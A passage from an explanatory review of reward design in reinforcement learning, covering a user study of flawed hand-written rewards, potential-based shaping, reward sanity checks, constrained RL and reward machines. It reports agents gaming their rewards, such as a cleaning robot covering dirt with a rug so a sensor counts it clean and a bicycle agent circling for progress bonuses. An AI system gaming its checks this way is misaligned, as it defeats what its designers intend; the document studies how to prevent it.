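Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people from four American research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. In an hour-long session, each participant talked aloud while choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and training at least three agents. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

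Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept their first. All but one shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy, using the participant's own discount factor, and comparing that policy's score with that of the best policy for the metric. This involved no learning, so a reward could not fail because of an unlucky training run. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task, although they had been told to find one that worked in every layout. Each training run had used a new layout, but with only a handful of runs in an hour, a participant could easily miss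 the hard ones.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts. They retrained every reward each person had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if one the participant had discarded scored over 20,000 higher with any of the three algorithms. This was true for 15 of the 22 participants (68%). One dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

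This figure is weaker than the one for invalid rewards. The threshold of 20,000 is a difference of four steps per episode over 5,000 episodes, and each participant had several discarded rewards and three algorithms, which gave several chances to cross it by luck. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%). The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it cannot show that the final reward was better than the discarded one under those conditions, as the definition of overfitting requires. Participants also had little reason to care about other algorithms, because the bonus went to the ten whose agents performed best with the algorithm and settings they had submitted.

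### Participant P25 and the agent that drinks for ever

In the recordings, most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match, which may explain why so many rewards were invalid. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. P25's reward was therefore [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

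A rough calculation for the four-by-four grid, where food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart, shows how this happens. It ignores discounting and assumes that an agent that drinks on every step never gets thirsty. Such an agent stays hungry and earns 0.3 per step. The agent could instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty (after ten meals on average), then walk back to the water and drink.

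| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, 0.3 per step | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Ten meals, nine at 1 and the last at −0.35 | 8.65 | 8.65 |
| Thirsty walk back, −1 per step | −3 | −9 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 6.85 in 17 steps | 2.65 in 29 steps |
| Average per step | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst strikes | 73% | 39% |
| Average per step, including failed trips | 0.32 | −0.08 |

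With the food 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns less than a third of what the agent would get by drinking. Most trips fail because the agent becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back, earning −1 per step. Even if the agent were still thirsty on a tenth of the steps it spent drinking, drinking would earn 0.17 per step, which is far more than going for food. With the food 3 steps away, eating earns slightly more than drinking. A designer who saw only layouts with the food nearby might therefore think the reward was sound.

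P25's ranking is a sensible judgement of the agent's prospects. A hungry agent that isn't thirsty can eat as soon as it reaches the food, whereas a fed but thirsty one must first cross the grid for water. But the learning algorithm already works out these prospects from future rewards. If the designer also puts them into the reward function, the agent collects reward for being about to eat on every step that it delays eating. Booth and colleagues consider this failure to account for how rewards accumulate the main cause of invalid reward functions. Potential-based shaping can add judgements about prospects to the reward without changing the best policy.

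Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation, and those who did could still choose a flawed reward. P23, for example, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but selected [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for that state. When food and water are far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay in that state.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) trained new agents on rewards from this study, and on rescaled versions of them, using three table-based algorithms under many settings. Two of the rewards differ only in the value given for being hungry but not thirsty. With [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], the agents averaged about 32 steps without hunger, and with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] they averaged 1.2. The best policy for this metric achieves about 96. All five rewards that made this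 value positive led to averages below 2. This mistake doesn't ruin training under every algorithm, since [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] had done well with DDQN.

Such errors are also hard to spot in a finished reward. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of these rewards and asked which would train the better agent. They chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. When also shown a score for how closely each reward's ranking of 12 example runs matched an expert's, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

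### From the grid world to robots and landers

Hungry Thirsty is a single toy task, most of the participants were students, and they had an hour, far less than the days or weeks that the robotics teams reported. Booth and colleagues point out that they could judge the rewards only because the task has a known metric, which many real tasks lack. More time might have exposed some of the invalid rewards, but a real reward has many more than four numbers that could be wrong.

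In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet. The students trained policies, watched videos of the results and revised their rewards. Two of the final rewards still had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Policies trained on the twelve rewards with PPO reached a typical score of 0.44, where 1 is the performance of PPO with the benchmark's own carefully engineered reward. Policies trained on the same rewards with the paper's proposed method reached 0.94. This difference cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the new method also received a signal for opening the cabinet, which PPO did not.

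The participants in Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, were more experienced. All 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad. They saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference within each pair, and the return that their current weights gave to each clip, but they could not train agents. Five participants had only this information and adjusted their weights 50 times on average. When the researchers trained agents on the five resulting rewards, agents trained on four of them never landed on the pad, while those trained on the fifth landed there in 99% of tests. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences, and their rewards led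 to landings in 63% of tests on average. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

As in the cabinet study, some of the failures were sign errors. Two of the 11 reward functions rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad and one gave it 20 for crashing, and no agent trained with any of the three ever landed on the pad. Other failures are harder to spot from the weights. Two participants chose identical weights for distance (−1), leg contact (1), crashing (−10) and safe landing (10). One also subtracted 0.1 for every step with an engine running and set the tilt weight to −1, and the trained agents never landed on the pad. The other had no engine penalty, set the tilt weight to −0.1 and added a small bonus for gaining speed, and the agents landed on the pad every time. The engine penalty may be to blame, since it adds up over a long descent, but the tilt and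 speed weights also differ. Checking the two functions against the expert's preferences would not have exposed the problem, because the one that failed matched them slightly better (0.68 against 0.62).

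## The case for hand-written rewards with safeguards

The case for writing rewards by hand rests on what designers know about the robot, not on their skill at guessing weights. An engineer who has repaired a robot's legs knows that fast swings and hard landings break them, even if the written requirement only mentions standing up. The engineer can write that knowledge into a reward term, and a colleague who reads the code can find the term and correct its sign if it is wrong. The approach also has a strong record. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simple shaping terms that came with no guarantee.

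Designers can keep writing rewards by hand with less guesswork. They can use a theorem to add guidance without changing the best policy, catch many bad rewards before training with simple arithmetic, and use constrained reinforcement learning to find the weights during training.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer who adds a bonus for progress wants the agent to learn the same behaviour sooner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added terms are safe in this sense. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, higher for more promising states. On every step the agent receives, on top of the task reward, the term

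F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

The proof adds up these terms over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) and every later term appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this term because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. This is useful in deep reinforcement learning, where training seldom reaches the best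 policy.

If an episode stops after T steps, the sum also contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent stopped. The designer has to remove this term and can do so by setting the potential to zero in every end state.

Suppose the parcel robot is holding the parcel at point A, two steps from the door, and point B is one step from the door. Delivery gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.99. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the door and no penalty for steps away from it. Another uses a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the door, which is −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the door.

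| Behaviour, starting at A | Return, task reward only | With the plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 9.90 | 11.89 | 11.90 |
| Shuttle between A and B for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 2.00 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Under the plain bonus, shuttling earns more than four times as much reward as delivering. Under the potential, the step from A to B adds 1.01 and the step back subtracts 0.98, so the robot gains no advantage by shuttling. The last column is exactly 2 higher than the first in every row because −Φ(A) = 2.

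The plain bonus goes wrong because its total depends on the route, and the robot can return to where it started with a net gain in reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any shaping term that cannot be written as a difference of potentials, there is some environment and task reward in which it changes the best policy. Such a term may still be harmless in the designer's own environment, for instance if the robot cannot turn round, but the designer has to show that case by case.

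Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into such a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away. Klassen simplifies the case to a row of four positions in which each step loses 1 point, each step forward earns a bonus of 3 and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so without discounting the agent can always increase its total by repeating the pair of steps once more before going to the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row,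 the same pair of steps loses 2 points.

### Choosing the potential, and what it leaves unfixed

The ideal potential is the best return the agent can achieve from each state. With it, the agent would only have to look one step ahead to choose its best action. This function is unknown before training, so the designer estimates it. On a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. When the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, their potential also took into account how many it had already collected. The parcel robot needs a similar potential, equal to minus the distance it still has to travel. Before the pick-up, that distance runs from the robot to the parcel and then to the door. Afterwards, it is the distance to the door alone.

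A poor potential slows training but does not change which policy is best. If the designer based the potential only on the distance to the door, the robot would at first tend to stay near the door, as it does with a plain distance reward, but the best policy would still fetch the parcel. In table-based Q-learning, adding a potential has the same effect as starting the table of estimated returns at Φ instead of zero, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience then corrects.

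Applying the theorem would have fixed participant P25's reward, which gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and produced an agent that drank for ever. If P25 had kept the task metric as the reward and used the same four numbers as a potential, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stayed at the water would have lost 0.003 per step instead of earning 0.3.

In larger problems, potential-based shaping may help more by making rewards easier to tune than by speeding up training. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on the running humanoid, potential-based terms made training only marginally faster than ordinary shaping terms. But they were much less sensitive to changes in scale, so the designer did not have to tune their weights as carefully.

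Adding a potential cannot repair a wrong task reward, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy for that reward stays the same. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor registers both as clean. Osei trained a deep Q-network on the sensor's reward, with a potential that guided the robot to the dirt and then to the bin. The trained robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

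Osei then subtracted 2 points, twice the sensor's reward, each time the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still holding some. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads, but it was still holding a third when time ran out. The improvement cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because Osei also filled half of every training batch with demonstrations of cleaning without cheating. The remedy also required a complete list of the ways to cheat. A designer can write that list for a world with six actions and one fixed layout, but could hardly do so for a warehouse.

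### Eight checks on a reward function

A designer can find many faults in a task reward without training an agent. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to published rewards for autonomous driving. Two concern process: whether the reward was tuned by trial and error, and whether the published description leaves out parts of the problem. The other six concern the reward itself.

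| What to look for | Driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Terms that pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Found in 13 of 19 papers, for example keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, or steering straight |
| Two runs that the reward ranks differently from any sensible person | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| The crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same | All 9 rewards accept more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
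| Loopholes that trained agents exploit | None catastrophic, but one racing car hugged the track centre and lost time |
| Missing outcomes | A reward without passenger comfort permits harsh acceleration |
| Outcomes counted twice | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing either of the last two is only a reason to look more closely. The entries for missing and double-counted outcomes are hypothetical, and the others come from the papers. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight had shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

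The second check takes a few lines of arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but under seven of the nine rewards they could calculate, the crash had the higher return.

The third check calculates the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same on average. Take a made-up reward of 1 per kilometre and −50 for a collision, on a trip of 10 kilometres. A parked car scores 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash halfway −45, so this reward passes the second check. Driving and parking break even at 4.5 completed trips per crash, or one crash every 50 kilometres. A designer who thought 50 was a severe penalty would see that it is far too small. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results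 with American accident figures. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair, and the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

A realistic collision penalty could teach an unskilled agent to stay parked, just as the penalty of 1,000 made the parcel robot stand still. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting from a reasonably good policy, or by starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small early weight counts as temporary shaping, and the final reward still describes the task. They accept trial and error for such shaping terms, and also when watching an agent has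 changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

These checks take little effort, but a reward that passes them may still be wrong, because someone has to think of the pair of runs that exposes the error. P25 would have had to imagine an agent that never leaves the water.

### Constraints in place of weights

Raising the collision weight by hand as the agent improves is close to what constrained reinforcement learning does automatically. A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and reward, plus one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The problem becomes:

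maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, J_k is its expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that cost. Researchers had mostly used this framework for safety during training, but Roy and colleagues used it to specify the behaviour they wanted.

With general costs, the designer has to guess again, since they can rarely say whether a limit of 20 or 200 is reasonable. In earlier work on constrained learning, researchers first trained an unconstrained agent to see what costs were typical. Roy and colleagues avoid the need for this by allowing only indicator costs, which equal 1 on steps where some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can take the limit directly from the requirement. "Keep the marker in view 90% of the time" becomes a limit of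 0.10 on the share of steps with the marker out of view. Their arena task had five such requirements.

| The cost is 1 when the agent is | Highest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 0.10 |
| Off the ground | 0.40 |
| In lava | 0.01 |
| Above the speed limit | 0.01 |
| Below the minimum energy level | 0.01 |

The agent still trains on a weighted sum, R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …, like the one in the grid search. The weights λ, called Lagrange multipliers, now change during training. In its simplest form the update is

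λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

where η is a small step size. If the agent spends 4% of its steps in lava and the limit is 1%, the lava weight rises. Once the share falls below 1%, the weight falls too, and the learner can attend to the goal and the other requirements. The designer never has to say how many points a step in lava is worth.

Roy and colleagues needed two additions to make this work with several constraints at once. The first, multiplier normalisation, deals with weights that grow without bound while the agent has not yet found a way to comply. They imposed an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With the ordinary update the weight kept rising and performance collapsed. They therefore gave each constraint an adjustable number z_k and computed the weights as

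λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The number a₀ has the same role for the main reward, whose weight λ₀ is 1 minus the sum of the other weights. One constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay bounded, and training did not fail in the same test.

Normalisation can leave the main reward with too little weight. If a₀ is 0 and z has risen to 3 for each of five unmet constraints, the main reward's weight is only about 1%. In the arena, agents trained this way obeyed all five constraints but never learned to reach the goal. The second addition, the bootstrap constraint, requires the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Its weight rises while the agent falls short, and the main reward is then weighted by the larger of its own weight and the bootstrap constraint's weight. Because the main reward also includes a reward for getting closer to the goal, the agent gets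 dense guidance, not just a signal on arrival.

### Results and remaining handwork

Agents learned to reach the goal and comply with each constraint on its own within 3 million steps. For all five constraints together, Roy and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps and averaged the results of five runs per method.

| Method | Reaches the goal | Meets the five limits |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Yes, quickly | None of them |
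| Five constraints | No | Yes |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with success as a bootstrap constraint | Yes, much sooner | Yes |

The method also worked with a second learning algorithm and in a much larger game world with buildings, uneven terrain and 50 jump-pads. There the agent had four constraints and needed up to 50 million steps. These results are good evidence that adaptive weights can satisfy requirements for which Roy and colleagues found no workable fixed weights, although they trained the fixed-weight agents for less time.

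The designer must still write a test for each behaviour, choose the limits, define success and supply a main reward the agent can learn from. Roy and colleagues also gave the arena agent extra inputs, including how often it had broken each rule so far in the episode and how much time was left. Although the designer no longer tunes the reward weights, the procedure that sets them may still need tuning. When Roy and colleagues moved to the larger world, they cut the learning rate of the multipliers from 0.03 to 0.00005 and lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80%.

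A limit on the share of steps also means something narrower than its wording may suggest. The arena agent is allowed to spend 1% of its steps in lava, and it can use up that allowance in one long crossing. Because the limit applies to an average over 2,000 recent steps, several good episodes can offset a bad one. A requirement such as "on no more than one trip in a hundred" needs a cost that counts trips.

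### Constraints in work of 2025 and 2026

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that constraints should replace fixed penalties throughout deep learning wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their three reasons is that, for some problems, no penalty weight gives the constrained solution. In their example, they minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, where sin(x) must not exceed a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point inside the interval where sin(x) equals the limit. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead always gives one of the two ends, whatever the weight c, so the result either breaks the limit (at x = π/2) or satisfies it but makes cos(x) as large as possible (at x = 0).

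The parcel robot shows the same effect. With γ = 0.99, the best policy took the wet short cut on every trip if the penalty was below about 0.55 and on no trip if it was above. An employer who permits wet wheels on one trip in ten cannot get that behaviour by choosing a penalty, because at that threshold all mixtures of the two routes score the same. The employer can instead state the limit directly as a constraint, and the solution is a policy that picks its route partly at random. Finding that policy may still be difficult; in their own example, Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version of the multiplier update.

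They also argue that penalties take more training runs to tune. In an example where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, finding a suitable penalty weight took seven runs, while a constrained method can need only one. Their remaining argument is that explicit limits improve accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning in a log of experiments, whereas raising a limit from 1% to 3% is a visible change that a colleague or an inspector can challenge. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a model may meet a limit in training and break it on new data, and that penalties work well enough for mere preferences.

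Ishihara and colleagues dropped the main reward and described their six-legged robot's task entirely through constraints. Twelve of these required the joints to be within a thousandth of a radian or a metre of the upright pose at the final moment, but did not restrict how they got there. With only these and a ban on falling, the robot stood up in simulation, which it had failed to do under the five hand-written rewards. The researchers then added constraints one at a time. When they banned the body from touching the floor, the legs' peak speed rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second, because no constraint yet limited it. A speed limit of 2.0 reduced the average peak to 1.1, which rose to 1.7 when they added a final constraint on tilt. The policy trained with all the constraints stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses.

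A constrained version of PPO failed to learn the task, while two constrained versions of SAC succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues also note that constraints alone are a poor fit when the aim is purely to maximise something, such as walking speed. For legged robots, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) takes a middle course by keeping a main reward and adapting the weights of the penalties.

Two members of Roy's team applied indicator costs to a driving benchmark. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans a car's path from camera images. They required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes, and made progress and comfort the main objective. They compared this with two sets of fixed weights and with using the benchmark's overall score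 as the reward. That score is the task metric, and it drops to zero if the car breaks a basic rule.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Weights chosen to fix the model's weaknesses | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
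| Overall score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraints | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With either set of fixed weights, the model made more progress and left the road more often than before training. Using the metric itself as the reward also lowered the metric, probably because a score of zero doesn't show which rule the car broke or how to improve. The constrained model did best overall, but it stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes, well short of the required 99%. The limit in a constrained problem is a target that training may miss, so the designer still has to measure whether the policy meets it. Two sets of weights are too few to show that no fixed weights would have worked.

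Girgis and colleagues found that the learning algorithm can distort the effect of the multipliers. Their algorithm samples several plans for the same scene and divides each plan's score by the spread of scores in the group. If it adds the reward and the weighted costs before dividing, changing one multiplier changes the spread and therefore the effective weight of every other term. Scaling each term separately before adding them raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774.

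The indicators in these methods test one moment or one whole run, and none of them expresses order. The designer still has to add memory to handle the word "then" in a requirement. One extra variable is enough for the parcel robot's two stages. With many stages, alternatives and exceptions, the designer has to write a small program to track progress, and can't use the shaping theorem or a multiplier to check whether that program matches the sentence.

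## The case for compiling the reward from a formal specification

A designer who writes a program to track progress through a task has already formally specified in code what counts as doing the task. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that agents do not perceive rewards in their surroundings, so someone has to program the rewards, even for a robot in the real world. If that person can write a program that recognises the desired behaviour, a compiler can compute the reward from that program, and nobody has to search for reward weights.

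Littman and colleagues compare the reward function to a computer program, the environment to its input and the trained policy to its output. A good program works on many inputs, but a reward written as a weighted sum often needs new weights when the environment changes. They therefore want an intermediate language between the written requirement and the reward function, in which the designer can specify the task once for all environments.

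The argument has four premises:

- The author can state exactly which runs of behaviour are acceptable.
- A program can tell, at every step, which of the basic statements in the specification are true.
- A mechanical translation yields a reward whose best policy is also the policy most likely to satisfy the specification.
- A learning algorithm can find a good policy for that reward in a reasonable amount of training.

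Only the premise about translation is purely mathematical, and it has a short proof for tasks with a deadline. The other premises depend on people, sensors and algorithms.

### The parcel requirement in temporal logic

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at a given moment. The parcel robot needs three: *parcel* (the robot holds the parcel), *door* (the robot is at the door with the parcel) and *wet* (the robot is in the wet area). The labelling function is the program that checks each step and returns the propositions that are true. In a simulator, it may only need to compare a few coordinates.

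Linear temporal logic, which engineers mostly use to verify hardware and software, joins propositions with "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators for time.

| Operator | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* is true at that step and at every later one |
| eventually *p* | *p* is true at that step or at some later one |
| *p* until *q* | *q* is true at that step or at some later one, and *p* is true at every step before *q* comes true |

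The requirement "Fetch the parcel, then take it to the door, and never enter the wet area" becomes

(not wet) until (parcel and ((not wet) until door))

The robot must stay dry until it holds the parcel, and then stay dry until it is at the door. Nesting the second "until" inside the first expresses the word "then".

Small choices in the formula change which behaviour satisfies it. If *door* meant only that the robot is at the door, a robot could satisfy the formula by picking up the parcel, dropping it and driving to the door alone. "Until" requires its first part to hold only before the step at which its second part comes true, so a delivery to a door that stands in a puddle counts as a success. The formula also doesn't restrict what happens after delivery, although the sentence contains the word "never". These last two differences have no effect on a trip that ends at a dry door.

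### Building the machine by hand

The designer can turn the formula into a machine by working out, after each step, what the robot still has to do. At first, the whole formula remains. Once the robot has picked up the parcel on dry floor, only "(not wet) until door" remains, and after the delivery nothing remains. If the robot gets wet before the delivery, no later behaviour can satisfy the formula. These four situations become the machine's states: Fetch, Deliver, Done and Failed. This assumes that the parcel lies some way from the door, so the robot cannot pick it up and deliver it in the same step.

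| Machine state | What happens in the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The robot enters the wet area | Failed | 0 |
| Fetch | It picks up the parcel on dry floor | Deliver | 0 |
| Fetch | Neither | Fetch | 0 |
| Deliver | It reaches the door with the parcel | Done | 1 |
| Deliver | It enters the wet area before that | Failed | 0 |
| Deliver | Neither | Deliver | 0 |

The trip ends in Done or Failed. The only reward is 1 for the delivery, and there is no penalty for getting wet. The robot avoids water because it can no longer earn that reward once it is wet.

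This reward has none of the faults of the hand-written one. The dry route, which reaches the door 40 steps after the pick-up, has a return of 0.68 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.14 with 0.95. The short cut through the wet area has a return of 0 with either, so changing the discount factor no longer sends the robot through it. Picking the parcel up repeatedly earns nothing. A small risk of skidding does not make the robot stand still, because standing still also earns nothing.

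A drawback of that last property is that the formula treats a wet robot and an undelivered parcel as equally bad. If every route carried a 90% risk of getting wet, the best policy would still be to attempt the delivery. An owner who would rather keep the robot dry than take that risk needs a different specification.

The discount factor still affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose the short cut is merely slippery, with a 10% chance that the robot touches water. At a discount factor of 0.99, the short cut then has an expected return of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the dry route, even though the dry route is certain to satisfy the formula. The robot would accept a risk of up to 18% to save 20 steps.

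Jothimurugan and colleagues give a remedy for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. The agent gets a reward of 1 after step H if the run satisfied the specification, and 0 otherwise. Every successful run then gets the same reward at the same time, so the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification. This proves the premise about translation for such tasks. But the agent waits even longer for its reward, which may make learning harder.

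### A formal definition of the reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states in which the task is still running (Fetch and Deliver).
- u₀ is the initial state (Fetch).
- F is a finite set of terminal states (Done and Failed).
- δᵤ gives the next machine state for each state in U and each set of true propositions.
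- δᵣ gives the reward, a number, for each state in U and each set of true propositions.

In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over environment states and actions. A designer can use it to penalise a running robot for the force in its joints while the machine tracks the robot's progress through the stages of a course.

At each step, the agent takes an action a and the environment moves from state s to s′. The labelling function L returns the propositions that are true of this transition, σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine then moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ).

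This reward depends on history, as does a bonus given only for the first pick-up. A robot that brings the parcel by the dry route should earn 1, and a robot that came through the puddle should earn 0, even though their last steps look identical.

The agent can learn from such a reward if it treats the pair (s, u) as its state. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if u′ is the machine state that δᵤ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The next pair and the reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the action, which is the Markov property, so any standard algorithm can learn the task and keep its guarantees. A table-based learner for the parcel task needs a table twice as large, half for Fetch and half for Deliver. A deep learner needs the machine state as an extra input.

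A finite-state machine can keep track of order, loops, conditions and alternatives, but it cannot count without limit. For example, it can reward a third visit to a room, but it cannot set a reward according to the total number of visits if that number has no upper bound.

### One bit of memory in the penalty example

In the penalty example by Littman and colleagues, the agent chooses between a route that always passes through one bad state and a gamble that ends in a trap with probability p. The gamble is the right choice, but when the discount factor is 0.8 and p is at least 0.2, no positive penalty on every bad step makes the agent prefer it.

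They repair this with one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has been in a bad state yet. The agent pays the penalty r on its first entry and nothing afterwards. With a reward of 1 for the goal, the expected returns are:

Through the bad state: −r + γ

Gamble: (1 − p)γ − pr

The gamble wins if r > pγ/(1 − p), and for any p below 1 some penalty is large enough.

| Probability p of the trap | Penalty needed if every bad step costs r | Penalty needed if only the first costs r |
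|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Above 0.16 | Above 0.09 |
| 0.19 | Above 3.04 | Above 0.19 |
| 0.30 | No positive value works | Above 0.34 |
| 0.90 | No positive value works | Above 7.2 |

The penalty still depends on the unknown p. The formula "(not bad) until goal" removes this dependence too, because its machine uses the same bit to withhold the reward for the goal from an agent that has entered a bad state. The route through the bad state then earns 0 and the gamble earns (1 − p)γ, so the gamble wins for every p below 1 without any penalty. (The text by Littman and colleagues names the other action at this point, evidently by mistake, since that action always violates the formula.)

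### From formula to machine by compiler

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to build the reward machine automatically in two steps. Existing software first turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of labels. The compiler then combines the automata into one reward machine, which runs them in parallel and gives a reward of rₖ whenever the history so far satisfies formula k. The paper proves that this machine gives exactly the rewards the formulas prescribe.

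The same method works for several variants of temporal logic, for regular expressions and for parts of some programming languages. Camacho and colleagues therefore propose reward machines as a common format, so that a team can write its specification in whichever language suits it and still use the same learning algorithms. The machine can become large because the automaton for a formula of length n has, in the worst case, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, and the sizes multiply when there are several formulas. Camacho and colleagues report, however, that the tools work well in practice.

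A compiled reward function can still reward the wrong thing. In one example from Camacho and colleagues, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. Once the agent has delivered the coffee, the run satisfies "eventually coffee, then eventually office" at every later step, so the machine compiled from that formula would keep giving reward. To prevent this, they had to add a clause that allows the agent to be in the office after getting coffee only at the final step.

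The amounts rₖ also raise the problem of choosing weights again when a task needs more than one formula. With a single formula, the amount doesn't matter as long as it is positive. But a designer who writes one formula for delivery and another for saving energy has to decide how much each is worth, just as in a weighted sum. The argument against searching for weights therefore applies most clearly to a task that fits into one formula.

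### Shaping rewards from the machine

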